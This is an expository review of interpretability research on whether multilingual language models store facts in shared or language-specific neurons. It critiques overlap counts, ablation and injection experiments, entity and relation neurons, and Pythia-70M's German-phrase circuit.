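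The low percentage comes partly from the number of comparisons. Two random sets of 50 units out of 768 share 10 or more with a probability of about 0.0008, so an overlap of 10 would be convincing for a single pair of languages. But Stańczak and colleagues compared 666 pairs for grammatical number, and their correction for multiple tests starts by requiring a probability below 0.05/666, or 0.000075, which takes an overlap of at least 12. The average overlap of 19 neurons in mBERT would pass easily, though some pairs of languages and many single facts will fall well below that average.

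Overlap also varied greatly between grammatical categories. In mBERT, it was significant in 40% of language pairs for number, 10% for case and none for mood. If overlap varies as much between facts, a single average for "factual knowledge" would be uninformative. Zhao and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion. They found no consistent grouping of languages by geography, and suggest that whether mBERT uses common neurons depends mostly on the particular fact. It used similar neurons in English and Chinese for some facts with a token in common, such as "Google" in prompts about who developed a product.

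Their main illustration is the prompt "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ___". The activity looks similar between English and German, and between Indonesian and Malay, but different across the two pairs. The city's name is "London" in all four languages, so the difference can't come from producing different words. It could still come from the wording of the prompts, since Indonesian and Malay are closely related and their templates are probably similar.

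The picture is also coarser than the count because it divides each layer's neurons into 16 groups and shows only the activity of each group. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, each group has 192, so two languages could match in the picture while using different neurons. The example suggests that one fact can have partly separate representations in different groups of languages, but it doesn't show which neurons the languages share.

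In languages with little training data, the active neurons also showed more activity and lay more often in the early layers. This alone would reduce their overlap with English, regardless of the fact being tested. For Chinese, some of the difference may come from faulty prompts, because one of the researchers, a native speaker, found templates that needed correction.

### Tracing facts to Wikipedia

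If a model uses the same neurons for a fact in two languages, it may have learned the fact separately from text in each language and merged the results, or learned it in one language and applied it in the other. Zhao and colleagues call the first case "shared" and the second "transferred". To tell them apart, they checked whether the fact was in the training data.

mBERT learned from Wikipedia, so they downloaded the 2018 editions in 53 languages and split the articles into passages of at most 512 tokens, the most that mBERT could take in at once. They counted a fact as present in a language if its subject and object occurred in the same passage. In a shorter version of the work from March 2025, Zhao and colleagues report that 6% of the facts mBERT predicted correctly in English had no such passage in English Wikipedia. In Afrikaans the figure was 76%.

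mBERT gets many of the facts without a source right by guessing rather than by transfer. It can complete "Sega Sports R&D is owned by ___" by copying a word from the prompt, and it can guess from the name alone that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean. Averaged across languages, the subject and answer shared a token in 25.8% of these facts, and the answer could be guessed from a name in another 22.0%. The remaining 52.2%, such as the fact that the series *Crime & Punishment* originally aired on NBC, are the candidates for transfer.

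Even 52.2% is probably too high. The rule for names covers only five relations, including citizenship and native language but not place of birth. The fact that Jean-Baptiste-Claude Chatelain was born in Paris therefore counts as hard to guess, although his French name makes Paris a likely birthplace. The Afrikaans sentence for "The capital of the United Kingdom is London" may also be misclassified. Some passage in Afrikaans Wikipedia very likely mentions both names, so the text search may have missed a variant of them. The search can also err in the other direction, because a passage can mention a person and a city without connecting them.

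Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer occurs but is limited, which fits the evidence. If a fact in Afrikaans was transferred from another language, it should activate especially similar neurons in the two languages. One could test this by comparing the overlap for facts without a source with the overlap for facts that have a source in both languages. Zhao and colleagues report the neuron counts and the tracing separately, so this prediction remains untested.

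### Sorting neurons by the number of languages that activate them

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, classified every neuron in a model, whereas a list of 50 leaves out nearly all of them. They gave the model the same input in ten languages and checked whether each neuron's activation was above zero at the last token, where the model predicts the answer. An *all-shared* neuron was active in all ten languages, a *partial-shared* neuron in two to nine, a *specific* neuron in one, and a *non-activated* neuron in none.

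They worked mainly with BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions, and repeated parts of the work on BLOOM, Llama 2, XGLM and mT0. One task was XNLI, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Another was fact probing, with 348 items about capital cities. In a third, they gave the model a false statement in one language and asked about it in another, to see whether the model would adopt the false statement.

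The fact prompts activated more partial-shared and specific neurons than the other two tasks, and far fewer all-shared neurons. This could mean that BLOOMZ handles facts in a more language-dependent way than inference. A simpler explanation is that the fact prompts' last token varies more between languages. The XNLI prompt ends with a question mark and the third task's prompt with "Answer:", so their final tokens are probably similar in most languages. A fact prompt like "The capital of France is" ends with a word that changes from language to language, and at least some of the neurons active at that position will be responding to the word itself.

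Almost no neuron kept its class across all 348 fact prompts. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, but the criterion is very strict. A neuron with a 99% chance of staying in its class on each prompt would have only a 3% chance of doing so on all of them. The finding does show that "all-shared" describes how a neuron behaves on a particular input rather than a permanent property of the neuron.

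To measure how much each class matters, Wang and colleagues set all the neurons in that class to zero and tested the model again. The table gives the size of each class on XNLI and the accuracy without it, in percent.

| Class set to zero | BLOOMZ: share of neurons | English | German | Llama 2: share of neurons | English | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 53.8 | 41.8 | 0 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
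| All-shared | 9.85 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 22.42 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Partial-shared | 10.30 | 52.9 | 40.4 | 17.48 | 59.1 | 48.4 |
| Specific | 3.12 | 53.7 | 41.7 | 4.75 | 59.2 | 47.3 |
| Non-activated | 76.73 | 36.6 | 31.6 | 55.35 | 30.5 | 13.8 |

Wang and colleagues highlight a 91.6% relative fall in BLOOMZ's German accuracy, from 41.8% to 3.5%. This does not mean that all-shared neurons make 91.6% of the contribution to the answer. The relative fall was larger for Turkish, at 96%, from 34.9% to 1.4%.

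XNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%. An accuracy of 3.5% means that BLOOMZ had mostly stopped giving any of the valid answers. This happened because the experiment switched off so many neurons. In an average language, the other classes together supply active neurons amounting to at most 9.6% of the total, so removing the all-shared class switches off at least half of the active neurons. Removing the specific class is a much smaller disruption. It switches off only about 0.3% of the neurons in any one language, because the rest of that class is already inactive there.

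Random removal is a weak control because most randomly chosen neurons are inactive anyway. On XNLI, removing a random 15% of neurons changed little. On the third task, removing a random 5% reduced Russian accuracy from 30.6% to 0.8%, below the 1.9% that remained without the all-shared neurons. Wang and colleagues call the effect of random removal minimal, which is true only of XNLI.

They also scored each neuron's output by multiplying the size of its activation by the length of its output vector. All-shared neurons had the highest average scores, but on the fact prompts partial-shared neurons made a large total contribution because there were so many of them. This result is more relevant to factual recall than the removals, which did not include the fact task. It also counts against a simple division between shared and separate neurons, since much of the activity comes from neurons that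 respond in only some languages.

### The missing comparison with a different fact

Like the success ratio of Chen and colleagues, overlap counts need another fact with the same relation as a control. Neurons that respond to capitals, city names or unfinished sentences will be active for the capital of France in both languages, and equally active for the capital of Italy, so a researcher also has to count the neurons that the fact about France in English shares with the fact about Italy in German. If the fact about France shares 19 neurons with its translation and 15 with the fact about Italy, only 4 of the 19 are specific to France, but if it shares only 1 with the fact about Italy, nearly all of the 19 are.

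Random lists cannot replace this comparison. Antverg and Belinkov found that Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 units for grammatical number, where chance would give 13. But in XLM-R, another multilingual model that fills in blanks, nearly every pair of lists overlapped more than chance would give, including lists for different grammatical properties, because some units rank highly for almost any property.

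The ranking by Zhao and colleagues removes part of the problem, because a neuron that responds equally to every capital never deviates from the average for capitals. But a neuron that varies widely can still appear on every list. For example, if its activation is 0 for half the facts and 10 for the other half, it deviates by 5 from the average on all of them, in every language. Calculating the overlap for pairs of different facts as well would fix this, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report it.

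In Dai and colleagues' English results, two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, out of about four each, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.17. This is a rough guide rather than a baseline for mBERT, because they used a different model and ranked neurons by attribution. Still, it is close enough to the 0.24 for translations that it is unclear how much of the overlap between translations is specific to the fact.

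A 2026 count has the same gap. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues studied 100 multi-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, using the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They chose the neurons by an attribution method and report a large core common to the languages, and others specific to one language.

The plot by Sun and colleagues divides the neurons into 15 groups, the same as the number of possible combinations of four languages. The groups add up to 238 neurons, and the largest has 39. If each neuron belongs to only one group, as is usual in such plots, at most 16% of the neurons are common to all four languages. Setting the top 50 neurons to zero removed nearly all of the model's accuracy, while removing random neurons had little effect, so the selected neurons matter for these questions. But Sun and colleagues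 don't compare the neurons for different questions, and one of their examples is a neuron for the United States, which could be selected for any question about an American.

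## Switching neurons for one entity or relation off and on

An overlap count shows which neurons two prompts both activate, but not whether the model uses them to answer. To test this, researchers change a neuron's activation while the model runs and check which facts it can still recall. Yona and colleagues did this for what they call entity cells, single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing.

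### Finding a neuron for an entity

Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a question set built from the Wikidata database. The entities were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly film and series titles. The researchers put each name into short English phrases, such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

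Some neurons have large activations on any text, so the researchers compared each reading with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 unrelated prompts. An activation of a becomes z = (a − μ) / σ. They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores highly if its activation is unusual for that neuron and nearly the same in every prompt about the entity. A neuron with z values of 9 and 11 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. One with values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800, because its standard deviation is only 0.005. This is a weakness because Yona and colleagues say they used two prompts per entity, and some of the more than half a million neurons in Qwen2.5-7B will have nearly equal values on both by chance. The interventions are needed to confirm that a top-ranked neuron is related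 to the entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top-ranked neurons lie in layers 0 to 5. Attribution methods usually find knowledge neurons much nearer the output, but they measure neurons at the position where the model produces the answer. A neuron at the name could help the model identify whom the prompt is about, leaving later layers to retrieve the answer.

The score also favours early layers. The phrases about an entity differ only in the words before its name, and the first few layers have mixed little of that wording into the name's vector, so activations there vary less. This can't be the whole explanation, because in four models from other developers the same score gave a wider range of layers, including deeper ones.

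### Reversing a neuron's output

Setting a neuron's activation a to zero removes its contribution a·v, where v is its output vector. Negative ablation multiplies the activation by a negative number. At a multiplier of −3, the neuron adds −3a·v instead of a·v, which is four times the change caused by setting the activation to zero.

For Barack Obama, the search found neuron 10,941 in layer 2. Yona and colleagues measured recall on a scale based on log probabilities. One end of the scale is the unmodified model's performance, set to 1, and the other is its performance when unfamiliar names replace Obama's. At a multiplier of −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump fell only to 0.996.

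Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recalling facts about Obama. However, a model could recall those facts without the neuron and still fail when the neuron's output is strongly reversed. The result at −3 does show that the output vector is specifically connected with Obama, since reversing it did not affect recall of facts about Trump.

The effect was specific to the entity for 131 of the 200 neurons, including those for Paris and Tokyo but not those for Berlin and Italy. However, whether a neuron counts as specific depends on which entities are compared. The search found the same neuron for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid, and both entries are among the 131. Japan and the Empire of Japan also share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search reads activations at the last token,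 so at least some of these neurons seem to respond to a name rather than to one particular thing with that name.

### Activating a neuron without the name

Yona and colleagues also tried switching a neuron on. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average internal state of an entity at the relevant layer. They then set a single neuron, the one for Obama, to a value based on its activation when his name is present. The test passed if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

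Each of the 131 entities had two questions. With the name present, the model answered 109 of the 262 questions correctly, and the main comparison covers only those 109. Activating the entity's own neuron recovered 63.3% of them. The average entity state alone recovered 1.8%, as did activating a different entity's neuron.

The 63.3% is somewhat too high, because the researchers kept the best of nine activation strengths for each entity. These ran from 1, which reproduces the neuron's usual value, to 200, which moves it 200 times as far from the average. But luck can't account for most of the result, because if each setting had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed only 15% of the time. Injection shows that many of these neurons write something that later layers can use to identify the entity. It is weaker evidence about whether one neuron does so at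 its ordinary strength.

### Paris under its names in other languages

The multilingual evidence is one displayed example, in which searches for Paris under its names in several languages all led to the same neuron, number 231 in layer 1. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same result for names in several scripts.

The researchers kept the phrases in English and changed only the language of the name. A prompt might begin with "The location of" and end with the Russian word for Paris. This tests whether the neuron responds to a foreign name in an English phrase, which is narrower than testing whether it has the same role in a Russian sentence.

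They also did not ablate neuron 231 on prompts in other languages. The neuron could be much less active in a Russian sentence than in an English one, or the layers that produce a Russian answer might not use its output.

The same methods worked less well in other model families. Qwen2.5-7B had 131 neurons that passed the suppression check. Injection succeeded for 74 of the corresponding entities with one neuron, and for 75 when the researchers could activate several at once. Success meant restoring at least 30% of the probability the answer had when the name was present, and clearly beating the controls. The table gives the results for the other families, again starting from 200 entities.

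| Model | Passed suppression check | Of these, passed injection | Same top neuron for altered names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

The last column combines misspellings, acronyms and foreign names, so it doesn't give a rate for languages alone. In OLMo, injection succeeded for about the same share of surviving entities as in Qwen2.5, but suppressing a neuron also affected the comparison entity. Perhaps these models spread an entity over more neurons, in which case a search for the single best one would miss most of the representation. Even within the Qwen family, the newer Qwen3-8B gave weaker effects and noisier matches between scripts.

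### Units for a relation, tested in six languages

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* applies a similar test to relations, such as a company's chief executive or the country where a landmark stands. The team studied 12 relations in Llama 2. For each relation, they scored every neuron by how well its average output separated English prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and selected the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons.

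Not all of these units are neurons in the sense used here. The team counted a neuron's gate and its linear input separately, and also counted each entry of the MLP's output vector. By this count, the 7-billion-parameter model has 835,584 units, and 3,000 units are 0.36% of the total. Setting either the gate or the linear input to zero silences one neuron, because the neuron multiplies the two. Setting an output entry to zero alters every neuron's contribution to the layer's output.

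The team tested the units on 50 facts per relation, using subjects that had not appeared in the prompts used to select the units. In English, switching the units off lowered accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random units changed little. The number of units needed to lower accuracy varied greatly between relations. Switching off only 50 reduced accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, but the model still got about 20% of people's occupations right with 50,000 switched off.

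The researchers also translated these prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and switched off the same 3,000 units. Accuracy fell in nearly all of these languages. Units that only detected the English word "country" could not have caused this, so at least some of the selected units contribute to the relation in other languages.

The evidence is stronger for the European languages than for Chinese and Japanese. The team revised the German, Spanish and French prompts until the model answered more than 30% correctly, but could not reach that level for some relations in Chinese and Japanese. With 50 facts, an accuracy of 10% means five correct answers, so losing two would be a relative drop of 40%. The results in other languages also compare accuracy only before and after the intervention, without the random units as a control, so a language the model handles less well may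 be easier to disrupt.

Some prompts also let the model answer by copying instead of recalling a fact. The French, Spanish and Japanese prompts about an athlete's sport give football as an example answer, which is correct for the player the researchers use as an illustration. In Chinese and Japanese, the name of the star 50 Persei E contains the full name of its constellation. Part of a drop on such prompts could come from interference with copying.

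In the 13-billion-parameter model, switching off the neurons for the relation between a landmark and its country reduced English accuracy to zero, but the model could still answer in German. The team concludes that the model handles some relations in a language-specific way. That may be right, but the difference could also come from the prompt format. The English prompt is an incomplete question followed by "Answer:", while the German prompt asks a complete question and begins the reply with the words for "It is in". Testing an English prompt in the German format would show whether the format is the cause.

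*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* adds a reason not to compare the sizes of these drops too closely. It reports that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, and that the choice of internal signal affects which neurons a search finds. It also argues that the relation between a product and its company is a mixture of narrower relations. Ablating neurons for one of these, the relation between a car and its maker, had a much stronger effect. A small drop in German may therefore mean that the 3,000 units were a poor selection for the relation in any language.

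### Telling a shared neuron from an additive one

If switching off a neuron causes a drop in several languages, the neuron could respond only to the concept, or it could be additive and also respond more strongly to one language. To tell these apart, an experimenter could use English prompts about Paris to find a neuron, switch it off, and measure the loss on facts about Paris and Rome in English and German. The table gives invented losses for three kinds of neuron, on an arbitrary scale.

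| Neuron | Paris, English | Paris, German | Rome, English | Rome, German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Conjunctive | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the loss for Rome from the loss for Paris in the same language controls for general damage, but it also hides the additive neuron's preference for English. The conjunctive neuron is still detectable, because the difference is 4 in English and 0 in German. For the additive neuron, the difference is 5 − 3 = 2 in English and 3 − 1 = 2 in German, so it looks as independent of language as the concept-only neuron. Its preference for English shows up in the losses for Rome, which the subtraction removes.

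The difference between 3 and 1 for Rome could also arise because the model is more easily disrupted in English, so the experimenter has to switch off comparison neurons from the same layer with similar activations. Random neurons are too weak a control because most are inactive. If switching off the comparison neurons also causes losses of 3 in English and 1 in German, the difference is due to the languages, whereas equal losses in both would suggest that it is due to the original neuron.

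Four details affect whether the losses are comparable:

- *The scale.* Log probabilities are better than percentage points, because the model usually starts from a lower probability in the weaker language. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and one from 0.30 to 0.20 are both a loss of one third.
- *Selection.* A neuron that ranks first on a set of English prompts has probably benefited from chance features of those prompts, so it will look more important in English than it is. Testing it on different wordings removes this advantage, and repeating the whole procedure with neurons found in German provides a further check.
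- *Activation and output.* Switching a neuron off removes more from the language in which it is more active. Injecting the same value in both languages removes that difference, so any remaining gap comes from how later layers use the output.
- *Backups.* A zero loss in German doesn't prove that the neuron is inactive there, because other neurons may compensate.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* reports 103 prompts that Llama 2 answered with 1,000 neurons switched off but not with 3,000. When only the additional 2,000 were switched off, the model failed on 25 of these prompts. It could lose either group and still answer the other 78, which gives an idea of how common backups are. The abstract of the paper's published version describes facts as depending on many neurons jointly, so an experiment on sharing should probably test groups of neurons as well as single ones.

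Researchers already use parts of this design for neurons that they select by language or culture rather than by fact. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) switches off each group's neurons in turn and tests the model on every group. It also switches off random neurons, which had a negligible effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) switches off each language's neurons in turn and measures the change in loss for every language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) usefully compares the effect of one language's neurons on a second language with the effect of the second language's own neurons.

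The closest result for facts concerns directions in a model's weights rather than neurons. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the weight directions involved in a set of translated facts into a part shared by all the languages and a smaller remainder for each language. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing one language's remainder mainly affected that language. This supports a mixture of shared and language-specific storage. But each direction combines many weights, so the result could come from a mix of concept-only and conjunctive neurons, or from additive neurons that contribute to both parts.

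## A circuit in which neurons recognise phrases only in German text

The most fully worked-out case of content combined with language involves stock phrases rather than facts. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model trained mostly on English. They found that it uses a neuron that detects German text to help complete certain German phrases. On their account, units in later layers respond only when both the phrase and the German signal are present, which is conjunctive selectivity. They call this a circuit, meaning a set of connected units that perform a task together.

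### Language neurons in the Pythia models

The German neuron belongs to a family that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discovered with sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A sparse probe is a classifier limited to a few neurons. Fitting a probe limited to one neuron means finding the neuron whose activation best predicts a given property. Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using European Parliament proceedings in Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch.

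The probes used each neuron's average activation over a passage, which can mislead because a neuron that responds only to French nouns will also have a high average on French passages. The researchers therefore also recorded activations token by token, and found neurons that were active on French text in general and almost nowhere else. The exceptions were French names and other words strongly associated with France, which activated the French neuron even in texts that were not in French.

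Gurnee and colleagues warn that their probes could be detecting a style or topic, since all the passages are parliamentary. Topic alone could hardly separate French from German, because the passages cover similar subjects in every language. But a neuron might respond only to French parliamentary prose.

Setting one French neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8%. Loss measures prediction error as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The same kind of intervention raised the largest model's loss by only 0.2%. That model has about 43 times as many neurons and probably spreads the work over more of them.

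### Neuron 669 in layer 3

The central neuron in the German circuit is L3N669, neuron 669 in layer 3. Pythia-70M has six layers, numbered from 0, so only layers 4 and 5 can use this neuron's output.

Quirke and colleagues collected 10,000 of its activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, fitted a threshold to 16,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of tokens classified as German that really are German) with recall (the share of German tokens that the threshold catches):

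F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

L3N669 reached 0.97. If precision and recall were equal, the threshold misclassified about 60 of 2,000 German tokens as English and about 60 English tokens as German.

A neuron that detected any language other than English could score just as well on this test. The earlier probes, which compared each language with eight others, make this less likely for L3N669, as does the neuron's output, which favours German words.

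To see how much the model relies on the neuron, the researchers fixed its activation at its average value on English text, so later layers received roughly the signal that English text would produce. In the fully trained model, this raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

### Direct and indirect effects

L3N669 can influence the next token in two ways. Its direct effect comes from its output vector, which stays in the residual stream until the end, where it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. Its indirect effect comes through layers 4 and 5, which read the residual stream and may write something different because the neuron was active.

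Quirke and colleagues used two runs of the model to measure each of the neuron's effects, direct and indirect. For the direct effect, they first ran the model normally and saved the activations of everything after the neuron. They then ran it again with the neuron ablated and the saved activations inserted. The later layers behaved as if the neuron were intact, so any rise in loss came from the missing direct contribution. For the indirect effect, they saved the later activations from a run with the neuron ablated and inserted them into a normal run.

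Both effects were large on German text. The researchers compared the neuron's output vector with 188 frequent tokens from each language to see what the neuron promotes directly. It strongly promoted the German tokens and left the English ones almost unchanged. At a given activation, this direct effect is the same whatever the text is about. It adds to the contributions of other units and does not require a unit that combines content with language.

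Predicting the phrases depends on the indirect effect. For example, if each word of "in der Regel" ("as a rule") is treated as one token, units in later layers raise the score of "Regel" after "in der", but only if L3N669 has signalled German. The researchers collected 189 such three-token phrases and tested them after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens, so a meaningful sentence was not necessary.

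Ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on these phrases. Doubling the loss, −log p, squares p, so a completion's probability of 0.6 would fall to 0.36.

### How a later unit can require both signals

A threshold lets a later unit respond only when both signals are present, just as it lets a neuron respond only to Paris in German. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phrase adds 6 to the later unit's input, the German neuron adds 4, and the threshold is 8. The phrase alone gives 6 − 8 = −2, and German text without the phrase gives 4 − 8 = −4. Both are negative, so the unit outputs zero. The phrase in German text gives 6 + 4 − 8 = 2, so the unit raises the score of the next token in the phrase.

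The published evidence for this arrangement consists of losses rather than activations in the later units. A later unit that responded to German text whatever the phrase, and favoured German word endings in general, would also produce an indirect effect. The loss was much larger on the phrases than on German text as a whole, which suggests that the phrase matters too, but the researchers had selected phrases with large losses. A more decisive test would measure the later units on all four combinations, including the same phrase after 20 common English tokens.

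### The order in which the parts develop

Quirke and colleagues repeated their measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of Pythia that its developers saved throughout training. Around checkpoint 10, the model rapidly acquired most of its ability to predict English and German. The German detectors and almost all of the phrases appeared at this point. L3N669 reached an F1 score of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30.

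Ablating the neuron made almost no difference to the phrases before checkpoint 30, but their dependence on it grew gradually over the rest of training. The researchers call the result a second-order circuit because it joins two parts that had already formed separately.

The effect of ablation also grew on German text in general, from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100. These figures don't depend on which phrases the researchers selected, so the selection probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, although the curve was bound to end high if they chose phrases for their dependence on L3N669 in the trained model. The sudden start is harder to interpret because it coincided with the warm-up, when the training schedule steadily increases the size of each update, so it may partly reflect the schedule.

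L3N669 was one of many German detectors. At some point in training, 229 of the model's 12,288 neurons had an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most lost their accuracy between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. The 0.85 threshold is less strict than it looks, since classifying every token as German would score 0.67. Even so, the result is a warning for studies that identify neurons by their activations, because a neuron can distinguish two languages well while the model makes almost no use of it.

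### Why the model might need a gate

After the early jump, the model gradually came to rely on L3N669 to complete the phrases, but its loss on them improved only marginally. Quirke and colleagues say they do not know why the circuit forms, but suggest that it reduces interference between features in superposition.

Phrases are likely candidates for superposition because there are many of them and each is rare. Two different phrases cannot end at the same token, so the model rarely has to represent both at once. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M that responds to "prime factors" and to "International Coven". Of the 20 examples that activated it most in 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 were German words beginning with "Schönhe". If a later unit relied on such neurons to recognise a German phrase, part of its signal would sometimes come from English text.

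Extending the threshold example shows how a gate could help. Without the gate, the unit receives no input from the German neuron and has a threshold of 4; with the gate, it receives that input and has a threshold of 8. The numbers are again invented, and negative results count as zero.

| Text | Phrase signal | German signal | Ungated unit | Gated unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, with the phrase | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
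| German, with the phrase, after ablation of the German neuron | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| English, with a feature that overlaps with the phrase | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| German, with a feature that overlaps with the phrase | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The gated and ungated versions complete the phrase equally well, which matches the flat loss. Only the gated version depends on the German neuron, which matches the growing effect of ablation. Gating helps on English text, where the ungated unit responds by mistake, so a test set of German phrases would not measure this benefit. The gated unit can still respond by mistake to other German text.

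This makes the guess plausible but doesn't confirm it. One could test it by giving the later layers the German signal while the model reads English and checking whether German completions become more likely. The test would have to hold the neuron's direct effect fixed, since that effect alone makes German tokens more likely.

### From phrases to facts

Quirke and colleagues selected phrases for which ablating L3N669 did great damage, mainly through later layers, so their results show that the circuit exists but not how common it is. They make no claim about German phrases in general, and they are unsure whether the neuron has other functions.

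Each phrase detector is a combination of several neurons, none of which need be conjunctive in the strict sense, so the detectors should not be counted as conjunctive neurons. The abstract uses the term "late layer neurons", but the researchers later state that the detectors are not aligned with the neuron basis. This may differ in other models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier work on the OPT models that found neurons dedicated to a few specific word sequences, with more of these neurons in the larger models.

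A phrase such as "in der Regel" also has no English version with the same tokens, so the model has little to share between the languages. By contrast, the same fact about the capital of France could support the answer in both. Completing the phrase requires only the last two tokens and the language, while recalling a fact usually requires information about a subject named earlier in the prompt. The closest equivalent in factual recall is perhaps the final choice of word, such as "Rom" rather than "Rome". The model could have a language gate at that stage and still store the fact once for all languages.

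### Later evidence from a larger model

A brief literature search found no replication of the German phrase circuit in a larger or more multilingual model, though some later work finds related components. For example, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

The closest comparison in a larger model comes from Arora and colleagues, who asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Using an attribution method, they found hundreds of neurons that strongly indicated the language of the prompt. These were spread through the model but were most numerous in the final layers. Tens of other neurons indicated the word's meaning or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. The neurons for individual words were in the early and middle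 layers. The automatic description of one in layer 2 mentions both the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fria", which both mean "cold".

No single neuron controlled the output language. If later units in Llama also depend on a language signal, that signal may come from many neurons together, so ablating just one, as in Pythia-70M, might not reveal it.

The search by Arora and colleagues was also unsuited to finding conjunctive neurons. They ranked neurons by AUROC, which for German is the chance that a random German prompt scores higher than a random prompt in another language, with ties counting as half. They singled out neurons with values of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

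A neuron that contributes only to the German question about "hot" would look almost uninformative about both German and "hot". One of the six German prompts scores higher than every prompt in the other languages, and the other five tie with them, so the AUROC for German is (1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.58. For "hot", which has nine prompts, it is (1 + 8 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.56. Finding such a neuron would require looking for high scores on single combinations of word and language, with several wordings of each question.

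## Neurons selected for a language, and whether they also carry content

Since 2024, many researchers have used ordinary text, rather than chosen facts or phrases, to search multilingual models for neurons like L3N669, Pythia's German neuron. If the neurons that respond to German also encode facts, some of the model's knowledge is tied to German. If they only signal that the text is German, or help turn an answer into a German word, the model could still store each fact once for all languages.

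### Two search methods from 2024

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, counted how often each neuron is active in each language. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language through a model and recorded the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation was above zero. They then divided each share by the sum over all languages, which gives numbers p that add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

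LAPE = −Σ p ln p

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is low for a neuron that is active mainly in one or two languages, and highest for one that is active equally often in all of them. Here is an invented example with three languages.

| Neuron | English | German | Chinese | LAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Often active, mainly in German | 2% | 90% | 8% | 0.38 |
| Rarely active, mainly in German | 0.02% | 0.9% | 0.08% | 0.38 |
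| Active in German and Chinese | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Active equally often in all three | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |

The first two neurons have the same LAPE because dividing by the sum removes differences in overall activity. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and dropped those that weren't active often enough in any language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language to be kept.

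About 23,000 of that model's 2.29 million neurons passed. Tang and colleagues assigned 836 of them to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of six other languages. The lists total about 34,500 entries, so each neuron was on 1.5 lists on average. The second layer had about 7,000 of these neurons, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. This fits the idea that a model converts each language into a common representation near the input and back again near the output.

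To test the neurons, Tang and colleagues set them to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the average rating for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it to 4.18. Removing the French neurons lowered the rating by 40% for French, but also by 35% for Spanish.

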